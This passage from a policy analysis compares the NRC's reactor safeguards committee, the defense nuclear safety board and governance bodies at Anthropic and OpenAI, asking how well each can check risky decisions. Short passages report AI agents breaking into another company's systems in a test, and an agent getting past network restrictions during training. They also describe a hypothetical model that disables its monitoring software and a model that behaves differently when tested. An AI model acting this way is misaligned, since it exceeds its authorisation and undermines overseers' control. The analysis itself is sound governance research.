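The panel costs little compared with the accidents it is supposed to help prevent. By Isaacman's figures, the Starliner mishap cost about $200 million, enough to fund the panel for nearly three centuries. That comparison leaves out the time NASA staff spend briefing the members, and it supports the case for the panel only if the panel's advice prevents accidents, which nobody has demonstrated.

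### The panel in 2025 and 2026

Soon after Trump's second term began in January 2025, his administration ended several of NASA's scientific advisory committees, including the one for astrophysics. Riddle reported for NPR, in *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards*, that the White House called the committees it had closed across the government "redundant, unnecessary or ineffective", and that NASA said it had merged several into one. The safety panel, which the law requires NASA to have, survived. It also has support in Congress, where Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House science committee, praised its independent oversight after its February 2026 report, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Commends Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel’s 2025 Annual Report*.

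Despite the risk to their positions, the members wrote in that report that budget cuts had pushed the International Space Station "to the brink of safe operations". They also warned that NASA's workforce would shrink to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, its smallest since 1960. An administrator cannot solve either problem without money from Congress, so the panel's duty to report to Congress is useful even when NASA agrees with the panel.

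The panel's public meetings became less regular for a time. It held four each in 2022 and 2023. A government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 forced it to cancel one, which it replaced with the December meeting about Artemis III. In 2026 NASA announced meetings for May 27 and August 31, and the panel met again in October, close to its normal schedule.

The panel's written record has not recovered in the same way. NASA's *ASAP Minutes from Public Meetings* includes a notice for the May 2026 meeting, but the latest minutes posted are from February 2024. Between annual reports, people who want to know what the panel said have to listen to the meetings or rely on the few reporters who do.

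## Nuclear safety boards in the United States, 1947–2026

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel can warn NASA, but NASA decides how to respond. Two US nuclear safety bodies also only give advice, but Congress gave each some formal influence over the agency it advises. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) must review every application to build or operate a commercial reactor, and its report becomes part of the public record. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees the plants that make and dismantle nuclear weapons, and the secretary of energy must publicly answer its formal recommendations.

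### The Fermi reactor dispute

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programs, asked a group of leading scientists to judge the hazards of its reactors. The physicist Edward Teller chaired the group for six years and later called it "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop" (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026, *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*). The Commission created a second committee in 1950 to study reactor sites. It merged the two in 1953 to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS).

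In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities that included Detroit Edison, applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan, later known as Fermi 1. It was a breeder, designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. The ACRS told the Commission privately that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". It also doubted that the company could answer the open questions before the reactor was due to start operating, and wanted the government to do more experiments with breeders first.

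The committee's reports were internal documents, but one of the commissioners, Thomas Murray, described its warning to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Commission for Congress. When the Joint Committee demanded the report, the Commission replied that it was advice given before a decision and therefore not for disclosure. The Commission then offered the report on condition that the members keep it confidential, and they rejected the offer. The Commission also refused the governor of Michigan's request for the report.

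On August 2, 1956, the commissioners voted three to one to let construction begin, with Murray against. They called the permit "conditional" because the company would have to settle the safety questions before it could get a license to operate. This was not reckless, because a reactor without fuel can't cause a nuclear accident. But it is harder to refuse a license to a company that has already spent its money on a reactor. A similar problem arises when a NASA manager proceeds "at risk" during a dispute.

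Labor unions challenged the permit but failed to stop construction. In October 1966, after the reactor had started up, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The committee's complaint ten years earlier had been about missing data, not this fault, so the accident does not prove the committee right.

### How publication changed the committee's power

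After the dispute, Senator Clinton Anderson asked the Joint Committee's staff to study how the Commission licensed reactors. The Commission argued that its advisers would be less candid if the public could read their reports. The staff did not believe that experts would change their findings for that reason, and pointed out that people at a licensing hearing could use a published report to question witnesses.

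Some of the committee's support came from business. Insurers were deciding whether to cover reactors, and Bowen and colleagues quote an insurance executive who told Congress that the committee did "an extremely useful function". General Electric's head of nuclear products wanted it to publish. Another insurance executive worried that public controversy would discourage people from serving on it.

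In 1957 Congress wrote the committee into law in the same act that limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. The Commission would appoint up to 15 members for four-year terms. The committee had to review and report on each application for a commercial power reactor, and the Commission had to make the report public except for classified parts. NRC's *ACRS 1957 Letter Reports* shows that by November the committee had written about the Dresden power station in Illinois and a General Electric test reactor.

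The committee still had no vote on any license, but from 1957 the Commission could overrule it only with the committee's reasons on the record, where opponents and reporters could find them. In 1956 the public had learned of the committee's doubts only because one commissioner went against the others and disclosed them. Applicants also had to take the committee's objections into account. In 1959 the committee wrote that it could not consider a new type of reactor planned at Piqua, Ohio, free of "undue public hazard" without a more substantial containment system, and the applicant agreed to install one.

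The duty to review every application mattered as much as publication. Without that duty, the Commission could have chosen which reactors the committee reviewed and withheld another project like Fermi. Congress later gave NASA's safety panel no such duty.

The duty soon became a burden because the Commission interpreted it to cover every change to an existing license as well. In 1962 a lawyer for General Electric proposed letting the committee decide what to review. He said that if the Commission's staff decided, people would question whether the committee was an effective check on the staff. Congress instead gave the choice to the Commission, but only for changes to existing permits and licenses.

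### What the committee does now

In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, and the committee moved to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC staff first write a draft safety evaluation of a proposed reactor. The committee then reviews the design as a whole and publishes its report. The staff publish a reply to any recommendations, and the commissioners settle any remaining disputes.

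The committee's members work part-time, for at most 130 days a year. In 2023 it had 12 members and the equivalent of 23 full-time staff, and it cost $5.4 million, nearly eight times the current budget of NASA's panel. The money pays for detailed technical work, such as the review of a small reactor designed by the company NuScale, which the committee discussed at 40 meetings between 2016 and 2020. In its final report, the committee found the design safe enough but listed unresolved risks, including the risk that water without enough boron might reach the core. Boron absorbs neutrons, so without enough of it a reactor that has shut down could start up again. When NuScale applied for approval of a more powerful version in 2022, it had changed the design to deal with these risks.

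The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, calls the reviews "lengthy" and often redundant. Bowen and two colleagues found that the time between the staff's advanced draft and the committee's report averaged 2.9 percent of the whole licensing period for eight combined construction and operating licenses, 5.3 percent for six site permits and 11.3 percent for two construction permits. These percentages exclude the hours that applicants and NRC staff spend preparing, for which no public figures exist. One of the colleagues, Richard Meserve, is a former NRC chairman, so he is not a neutral judge of the agency's procedures.

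The reviews often change little. In the six site-permit cases, the committee asked for a change once, when it wanted the NRC staff to say more about explosions on the Mississippi River near the Grand Gulf plant. The committee reported that the NRC had accepted about 85 percent of its 2023 recommendations in full and the rest in part. That could mean the committee is influential, or that it mostly asks for things the staff are willing to do.

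### The executive order of May 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, an order intended to speed up reactor licensing. It directs that the personnel and functions of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards "be reduced to the minimum necessary" to meet the committee's legal obligations. The committee's licensing reviews are to focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy", but the order does not specify who decides what is novel.

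An executive order cannot repeal a law, so the committee must still review each new reactor application. The NRC first waived reviews that only its own rules required. Those rules sent every application to extend a plant's license to the committee, but the NRC exempted the Perry plant in Ohio and the Clinton plant in Illinois, citing the order. Bowen and colleagues thought it bad practice for a regulator to keep exempting itself from its own rules, but agreed that most renewals no longer need the committee, since the NRC had approved 89 of them by July 2025.

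The committee also narrowed its own work. When it reviewed the NRC's proposed rewrite of reactor rules in 2026, it covered only the "unique, novel, and noteworthy aspects" of five topics, according to an ACRS letter.

The NRC published a broader rule on November 17, 2026, which will take effect on February 1, 2027, unless the agency receives significant objections by December 17. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that it:

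- ends the automatic review of license renewals
- ends the committee's regular reviews of NRC safety research
- withdraws its right to propose a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days
- sets a minimum of seven members, where the committee recently had nine
- treats emergency planning outside the plant as beyond the scope of its reviews.

Excluding emergency planning is odd given the committee's history. In 1966 it reported that nobody was paying enough attention to emergency plans, and the regulator eventually set minimum requirements for them. Under the new rule, the committee could take up such a subject only if the commissioners asked.

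The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change puts the committee's expertise "where it matters most", and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed the rule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). There is a reasonable case for the rule, because reviewing the tenth copy of an approved design is a poor use of 15 part-time experts. The savings are modest, at most about $390,000 a year by the NRC's estimate, or 7 percent of the committee's 2023 cost.

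Congress may make a bigger change. The House has passed the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act, but the Senate has not yet acted. An early draft would have limited the committee to applications that the NRC referred to it, reversing the part of the 1957 law that kept the agency from choosing which applications the committee reviewed. Bowen and colleagues would let the committee's members decide whether to decline routine cases. They think leaving this decision to the members matters more now that the president has dismissed an NRC commissioner without giving a cause and the White House reviews the agency's rules. Commissioners who fear for their jobs might prefer not to hear from the committee about a reactor the president wants.

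### Why Congress created a board for weapons plants

None of this applied to the factories and laboratories that built nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy and its predecessors ran them in secret for four decades and judged their safety themselves. In the 1980s, reporters described worker safety violations and contaminated air, soil and water there, according to AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in September 1988.

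The secretary of energy remained both operator and regulator of the plants, and the board advises the secretary in both roles. The president appoints the board's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. Its inspectors work full-time at five sites, and workers can bring safety complaints to the board (Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). By law, the board does not oversee Naval Reactors, the program whose safety record the Columbia investigators admired.

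The board cannot fine anyone or close a plant, and the department does not have to follow its recommendations. But the department must reply publicly, according to the trade publication ExchangeMonitor. If the secretary accepts a recommendation, the department writes a plan to carry it out, and the board evaluates the plan.

### Recommendation 2004-1

One recommendation illustrates the procedure and also applied the lessons of Columbia to the nuclear weapons program. In 2003 and 2004 the department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs most weapons work, wanted to hand more of its safety oversight to field offices and contractors. The board held eight public hearings on whether this could make a rare but disastrous accident more likely. It heard from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board and Naval Reactors. It also studied the Davis-Besse power plant in Ohio, where inspectors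 had found deep corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel.

DNFSB's *Recommendation 2004-1 to the Secretary of Energy* (2004) lists signs that safety was already declining. At Rocky Flats, a closed weapons plant in Colorado, a fire broke out in a sealed work cabinet after staff used a generic procedure for efficiency instead of one written for the particular hazards. Headquarters had begun to lose safety experts before the field offices had replacements. The board asked the department not to delegate safety authority until it had shown that the recipients were competent. It also asked for a "central and technically competent authority" over safety requirements and waivers, much as the Columbia investigators had.

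The members approved the recommendation unanimously on May 21, 2004, and sent it to Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham. It appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on June 7, and the public had a month to comment. His department accepted it on July 21.

In December the board sent the department a report on how organisations that do dangerous work can manage safety. Nine days later Abraham sent the board his plan, which promised "Central Technical Authorities with a strong and active role". The board replied to his successor, Samuel Bodman, in February 2005. In June the department produced a revised plan with more detail about the new authorities, and in August the board accepted it with a condition (DNFSB, 2005). The board could not order any of these changes, but it did not accept the plan for more than seven months.

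The board kept the recommendation open for another nine years and held hearings on it in 2010 and 2011. It closed the recommendation in 2014, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Closes Nuclear Safety Oversight Recommendation* (2014). At that point it had not fully verified the part of the plan about the federal government's own ability to check safety, and it mentioned recent shortcomings in that area.

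The Department of Energy did set up the central technical authorities. According to an October 2007 letter in the department's log, one of them had completed a commitment under the plan, more than a year after NASA began to abandon its first version of the idea. But the authorities were weaker than what the Columbia investigators wanted. The nuclear safety board's recommendation does not mention separation from cost and schedule, and the department gave the role to its under secretaries, who also ran the programs. Senior officials therefore made decisions about requirements with advice from technical staff, but they were still responsible for production.

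It is hard to tell whether the authorities made the plants safer. Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that ten years without one would prove little, and the board judged the department's paperwork and staffing more than its results.

### Disputes over access

The board's advice depends on the information it can get. In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which let officials withhold drafts and other papers written before a decision. The Atomic Energy Commission had withheld the report on the Fermi reactor on the same grounds in 1956. The order also limited the board's oversight to risks to people outside a site's boundary, although the workers inside are usually the first in danger. The board objected that the law gave it broader access.

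Congress sided with the board in the defence authorization act for 2020. The board's legal mission, as Sosson quotes it, now expressly includes "the health and safety of employees and contractors".

The dispute returned in the summer of 2026, when the board's chair told Congress that the department had denied it unredacted reports from senior officials, operational databases and schedules of very hazardous work, according to Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026). Without the schedules, inspectors cannot arrange to watch dangerous jobs. The department says it typically gives the board more than 3,000 documents a year, but that number doesn't show whether the schedules are among them. *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), on the campaigning website nuclear-news, complains of similar restrictions at Los Alamos in New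 Mexico, where the department is increasing production of plutonium cores for warheads.

### A five-member board with one member

The board needs three members to make a formal recommendation. It lost its quorum for a time in 2023, and again when its former chair, Joyce Connery, retired in early 2025. Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, left in October 2025 when his term ended. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that this left Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, as the only member. She was still the only member in August 2026.

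The 2020 act that protected the board's access also stopped members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms expired, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Before that, members could stay while the president and Senate looked for a successor.

The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025, citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that after a year without a quorum the agency could in effect offer "only nonbinding advice". The board's recommendations were never binding either, but the secretary had to answer them, whereas advice from its staff requires no answer.

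The staff are still at work. Before leaving, Summers gave senior officials the power to demand reports from the department, according to ExchangeMonitor. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) describes a report on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos that the agency sent the department that same month.

Filling the board's vacancies would not guarantee that it works well. GAO noted that earlier reviews had found the agency becoming less effective, largely because its members got on badly. The agency had since dealt with most of those problems.

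### The two bodies compared

| Test of independence | ACRS | DNFSB |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members | The NRC it advises | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Who pays | The NRC | Congress, through a separate budget |
| Staff and data | NRC employees; applicants must supply data to get a license | Its own experts and site inspectors; data from the department, which has withheld some |
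| Who sets the agenda | The law, for new reactors; increasingly the NRC for other subjects | The board |
| Can it publish | Yes, and for reactor applications it must | Yes, except for classified material |
| Can it stop work | No, but a new license has to wait for its report | No |

The defense board looks more independent on most of these tests, but by late 2026 it was in the worse position. A president can disable it by leaving seats empty, and the department can keep running its plants without it. The NRC has a reason to keep the reactor committee working, because by law it needs the committee's report on every new reactor. The committee's role in licensing has protected it better than the separate appointment of members has protected the board.

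### Copying either body for AI

An AI version of the ACRS would be a panel of part-time outside experts who reviewed each new model before release and published their doubts. The ACRS reviews reactors that need a federal license, but no US company needs federal permission to release an AI model, so a developer could release one immediately despite the panel's doubts. In Senate testimony in May 2023, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. He also called for independent audits, but not for a standing committee of this kind.

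Even with a license, the pace of review would be a problem. The ACRS took years to review NuScale's design, while AI companies release new models every few months. The committee reviews later versions faster by looking mainly at the changes, as it did when Westinghouse enlarged an approved reactor. This approach would work less well for AI if a small change in training can give a model unexpected abilities. It would also revive the argument over who decides what is novel enough to review.

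The defense board's procedure would be easier to copy without a license. An outside board could send a recommendation to a company's chief executive, who would have to accept or reject it publicly by a fixed date and publish a plan for anything accepted. The board might recommend that a frontier AI developer stop using a model for internal research until someone had explained a failed safety test. But Recommendation 2004-1 took ten years to close, which is far too long for a model that its developer may replace within months. The law also requires the secretary of energy to respond, whereas a company that had only promised to respond could stop after the first recommendation it disliked.

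## Safety officers, committees and boards inside AI companies

Because AI models need no federal license, the people who can stop a release mostly work for the company or sit on its board. The leading developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, have published frontier safety frameworks. A framework sets out the safeguards a model needs if it has certain abilities, much as a NASA requirement sets out how fast a valve must close. Someone has to decide whether a model meets the framework and what to do if it does not.

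### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Version 3.4 dates from July 2026. The policy makes one staff member, the responsible scaling officer, responsible for carrying it out. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, monitors whether the safety work has enough resources, and decides what the policy means in unclear cases.

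The officer's post resembles a technical authority, but the officer shares the main decision with the chief executive, who also has to think about revenue and rivals. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report on the models in public use and the riskiest ones in internal use. The chief executive and the officer decide whether the report's assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They normally tell the board afterwards. The approval procedure has no rule for a disagreement between the two.

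The policy's governance rules also do not specify who appoints the officer, who can remove the officer, or whether the officer may hold commercial duties too. If the chief executive can dismiss the officer, the officer's approval is a much weaker check than it appears.

Other employees provide some protection. At least 200 of them receive each Risk Report in full, and the public gets a redacted version. Until July 2026, the policy entitled all staff with ordinary clearance to the full text. Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously, and they can choose a recipient other than the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board hears about employees' reports every quarter.

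### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. To strengthen this arrangement, it gave a special class of shares to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which uses them to elect directors. Anthropic chose the first trustees, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Serving trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company. The trustees own no Anthropic shares themselves and are paid only for their time.

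Anthropic designed the trust for five people, but listed four when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined it: Bernanke, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. None of them is known mainly for technical work on AI, so they depend on others to tell them whether a test result is alarming.

The trust's power over the board has grown. In December 2023 it elected one of five directors, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee even once it had chosen three, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. It has since chosen directors including Jay Kreps and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, as Anthropic noted when two trustees stepped down.

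In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Under the filing, the trust can elect and remove most of the board's directors, but it can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, itself and would have to persuade those directors to do it, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The seven co-founders, including Amodei, get 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

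The trust's majority may be less secure than it sounds. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a news aggregator's account of the filing, the board would have seven seats. The trust would fill three alone, and other shareholders would fill three. The trust would nominate the seventh director, but couldn't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the aggregator expects the founders to control. If that is right, the trust alone would control three of the seven votes, one short of a majority.

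Nasdaq-listed companies normally need independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The trust's power over the board therefore allows Amodei, a founder, to help decide on the trust's seventh director.

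The Standard also reports that the board has a safety and risk committee. Its two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

#### When the trust has a vote on safety

Anthropic's trustees mostly advise. Since April 2026 they have had a right to regular briefings, and they can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, whose reviewers need their approval. They have a veto only when Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the claim that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. In that case, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report.

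Such arguments deserve extra scrutiny because every company can make them. Suppose five companies each release a model with an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 41 percent. If one company held its model back, the chance would fall to about 34 percent, so each company can truthfully claim that its own release adds less than 7 percentage points. If all five release their models for that reason, the risk stays at 41 percent.

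Someone at Anthropic first has to decide that the argument matters enough to need the trust's approval. The shuttle program had similar discretion over which foam strikes to call anomalies.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, relies on a committee of directors to oversee safety. This Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company that builds and sells the models. The computer scientist Zico Kolter chairs the committee, which oversees safety practices in both organisations.

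In September 2026 the nonprofit's board appointed Paul Christiano. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both the nonprofit's board and the company's. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, however, he is a full member of the nonprofit's board and of the safety committee, but only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

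In Christiano, OpenAI chose an unusually critical board member. He has warned that AI development could soon lead to a catastrophic loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). He can also understand a technical evaluation without help. The announcement describes him as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, where he will stay out of model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

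Press accounts differ on what the committee can stop. In *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, Peters reported for The Verge that the committee gained the authority to delay launches over safety concerns in September 2024. Jordan News says it has final authority over the release of new models. A committee that can delay a launch has to notice a problem and act in time, whereas one with final authority can withhold approval until someone answers its questions.

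#### The staff below the committee

A board can act only on the information it receives. In 2024 OpenAI's Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which chose the cases to send to the company's leaders and the board. The leaders decided what to do, and the board could overrule them. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, pointed out that the chief executive appointed the advisory group after consulting the board, that its membership rotated every year, and that no rule protected its members from removal. The board therefore relied for its information on people chosen by the executive it was supposed to check.

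#### A late test result at each company

Suppose a test finds, a week before release, that a new model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it, and nobody knows why. At Anthropic, the responsible scaling officer could refuse to approve the release, but would then have to resist pressure from the chief executive. If the company released the model anyway, employees could report a breach of the policy. The trustees might learn about the fault at a briefing, but they would have a vote only if Anthropic was relying heavily on comparisons with its rivals.

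Under OpenAI's 2024 arrangement, the testers could take the result straight to the chair of the advisory group. If the group decided the fault was not a real problem, it could recommend doing nothing. The committee could still delay the launch, but only if one of its members found out in time.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three large developers also kept these decisions in-house in the frameworks they published in 2025. Under Google DeepMind's framework, plans for dealing with a dangerous ability went to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Under Meta's, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or demand more safeguards. xAI proposed naming a staff member as "risk owner" for each major hazard. These are the companies' own descriptions, and the arrangements may have changed since.

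### The functions the Columbia board wanted

The Columbia board's Recommendation R7.5-1 listed eight functions for a technical authority. Anthropic and OpenAI cover many of them in some form. The entries for OpenAI's staff describe the situation in 2024.

| Function in R7.5-1 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Develop and maintain standards | The chief executive and scaling officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the trust | The safety committee oversees safety practices |
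| Be the only body that grants waivers | The scaling officer decides how the policy applies | Leaders decided what to do about a risk; the board could overrule them |
| Analyse trends and risks | In-house experts, in the Risk Reports | The Preparedness Team |
| Own the systems for reporting hazards | The scaling officer and at least one other executive receive reports of breaches | The Preparedness Team reported to the Safety Advisory Group |
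| Analyse hazards across the whole system | The Risk Reports include an overall assessment | Caputo describes no separate duty |
| Decide what is an anomaly | The chief executive and scaling officer judge the risk assessment | The Safety Advisory Group chose which cases to pass up |
| Independently verify readiness | The scaling officer approves releases, but decides with the chief executive | The safety committee can delay a release |
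| Approve recertification | Later Risk Reports cover models already in use | Caputo describes no equivalent |

The Columbia board also wanted the independent technical authority it proposed to have no responsibility for schedule or cost. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive takes part in several of these decisions. OpenAI's committee is more independent of the managers but has less direct access to the test results. Nearly all of this information comes from the companies' own rules, which do not show how often an officer or committee has refused anything.

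### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

The strongest action by any of these bodies came on November 17, 2023, before most of them existed, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he was "not consistently candid" with it. Altman had helped design a structure in which the directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, so they were entitled to dismiss him even if doing so destroyed the company's value of more than $80 billion.

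Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had pressed for his return, as had venture capital firms and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable shares.

This board had far more formal power than NASA's safety panel, but it could not enforce its decision because a company can't do much without staff and money. The directors had acted over Altman's honesty with them, not over a particular dangerous model. Employees might have been less willing to follow him if the board had published a failed safety test. The case is good evidence that investors and staff can defeat a board, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a board blocked a release.

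Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether it could happen there. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she thought it could. Both may have been partly right. The trust cannot dismiss a chief executive over a weekend, which makes a sudden crisis less likely but also makes the trust a slower check.

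### The end of the Superalignment team

In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which had studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and moved the remaining members into other research groups. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had quit. Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. Altman acknowledged the criticism and said the company had much more to do.

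OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on May 28, less than ten days after the team ended (Fortune, 2024), so the committee had no part in the decision. It had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board, and its first members included Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that he left that September, when the committee became more independent.

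According to Caputo, almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left between the change of board and October. A committee of directors does not make up for such losses, because somebody has to find the problems before the directors can discuss them.

### Anthropic's policy rewrite of February 2026

A company that controls its own safety requirements can change one it finds hard to meet, as the shuttle program did with its debris rule, so it has little need for waivers.

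Anthropic had already made small changes of this kind. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline set by its policy. It publicly reported the delay, judged the risk minimal, and extended the interval to six months, arguing that frequent deadlines had led to rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protecting models against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes, and they may be good ones, but the company itself judged whether they were sufficient.

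The change of February 24, 2026, was much larger. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy had committed Anthropic to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version replaced this with promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay as necessary for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if its protections are worse than those of its competitors with such models, and all of those competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe.

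Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to release will probably be greatest. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in that situation. It also has a serious argument for the change, which is that it can't guarantee the safety of very advanced AI by itself. If it stopped and a less careful company released a similar model a month later, the world would be no safer.

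Under Anthropic's current rules, the chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. If the company followed the same procedure in February, the scaling officer, who was responsible for enforcing the pledge, helped propose dropping it, and the trust was consulted but had no vote.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have triggered further requirements. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. The timing does not prove that this difficulty led to the rewrite.

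The definition of that threshold matters even more now because Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models that cross it. In July 2026 the company revised the definition again, so that the threshold does not count as crossed if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway acceleration and has been hard to define. That purpose is reasonable, but under the revision AI tools could do a great deal of the research without triggering either promise.

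### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved release

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and announced the pause on August 18. It said in its post *Path to Astra* that it had held back its largest planned training run until August 28.

In September an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. Days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

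These decisions were costly, and they count against the view that AI companies never slow down for safety. It is harder to draw conclusions from them about the Safety and Security Committee, because the reports attribute them to OpenAI as a company and leave open whether the committee ordered a pause, advised one or learned of it afterwards. Even if the committee had final authority over releases, that would not show it had a role in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, because managers would need its consent to release a model but not to shelve one. Christiano, whose appointment Axios reported on September 9, arrived too late to have influenced the August pause.

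The distinction will matter when managers and the committee disagree. A chief executive who pauses training after an embarrassing break-in may be under less pressure to pause when the only evidence is an ambiguous test and a rival has just released a better model.

### Internal audit and the three lines

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, proposes internal auditors as a remedy for directors' dependence on managers. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk management works and report to the board, not to the chief executive. At an AI company they could examine whether the safety tests were adequate, tell the directors when a manager's summary was too optimistic, and give worried employees someone to approach.

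Auditors would provide safety assurance, so they could report a bad decision but not prevent it. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers might win auditors over, and that auditors' usefulness is limited by their ability to recognise bad practices. An auditor who can confirm that a test took place, but can't tell whether the model behaved differently because it was being tested, may wrongly reassure the board.

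Many companies manage risk through a scheme called the three lines. The managers who build a product are responsible for its risks, separate risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups. Anthropic's scaling officer fits awkwardly into this scheme because the officer both approves releases and oversees compliance with the policy.

Adding lines of oversight helps only if the people in them notice different problems. AI companies would struggle to ensure this, because few people understand the most advanced models well. Christiano, for example, led alignment research at OpenAI, was later a trustee of Anthropic's trust, advised the government's testing office, and now helps to oversee OpenAI.

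### Protection from removal

Caputo would model protections for safety staff at AI companies on those of independent federal agencies. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for a stated cause, and the Reserve funds itself with interest on the securities it holds. The president therefore has few ways to punish them for refusing to lower interest rates before an election. Caputo suggests that an AI company's board ratify the appointment of its safety staff and protect them from dismissal, and that the company set aside money for their work that does not depend on its growth. The same protections would suit Anthropic's scaling officer.

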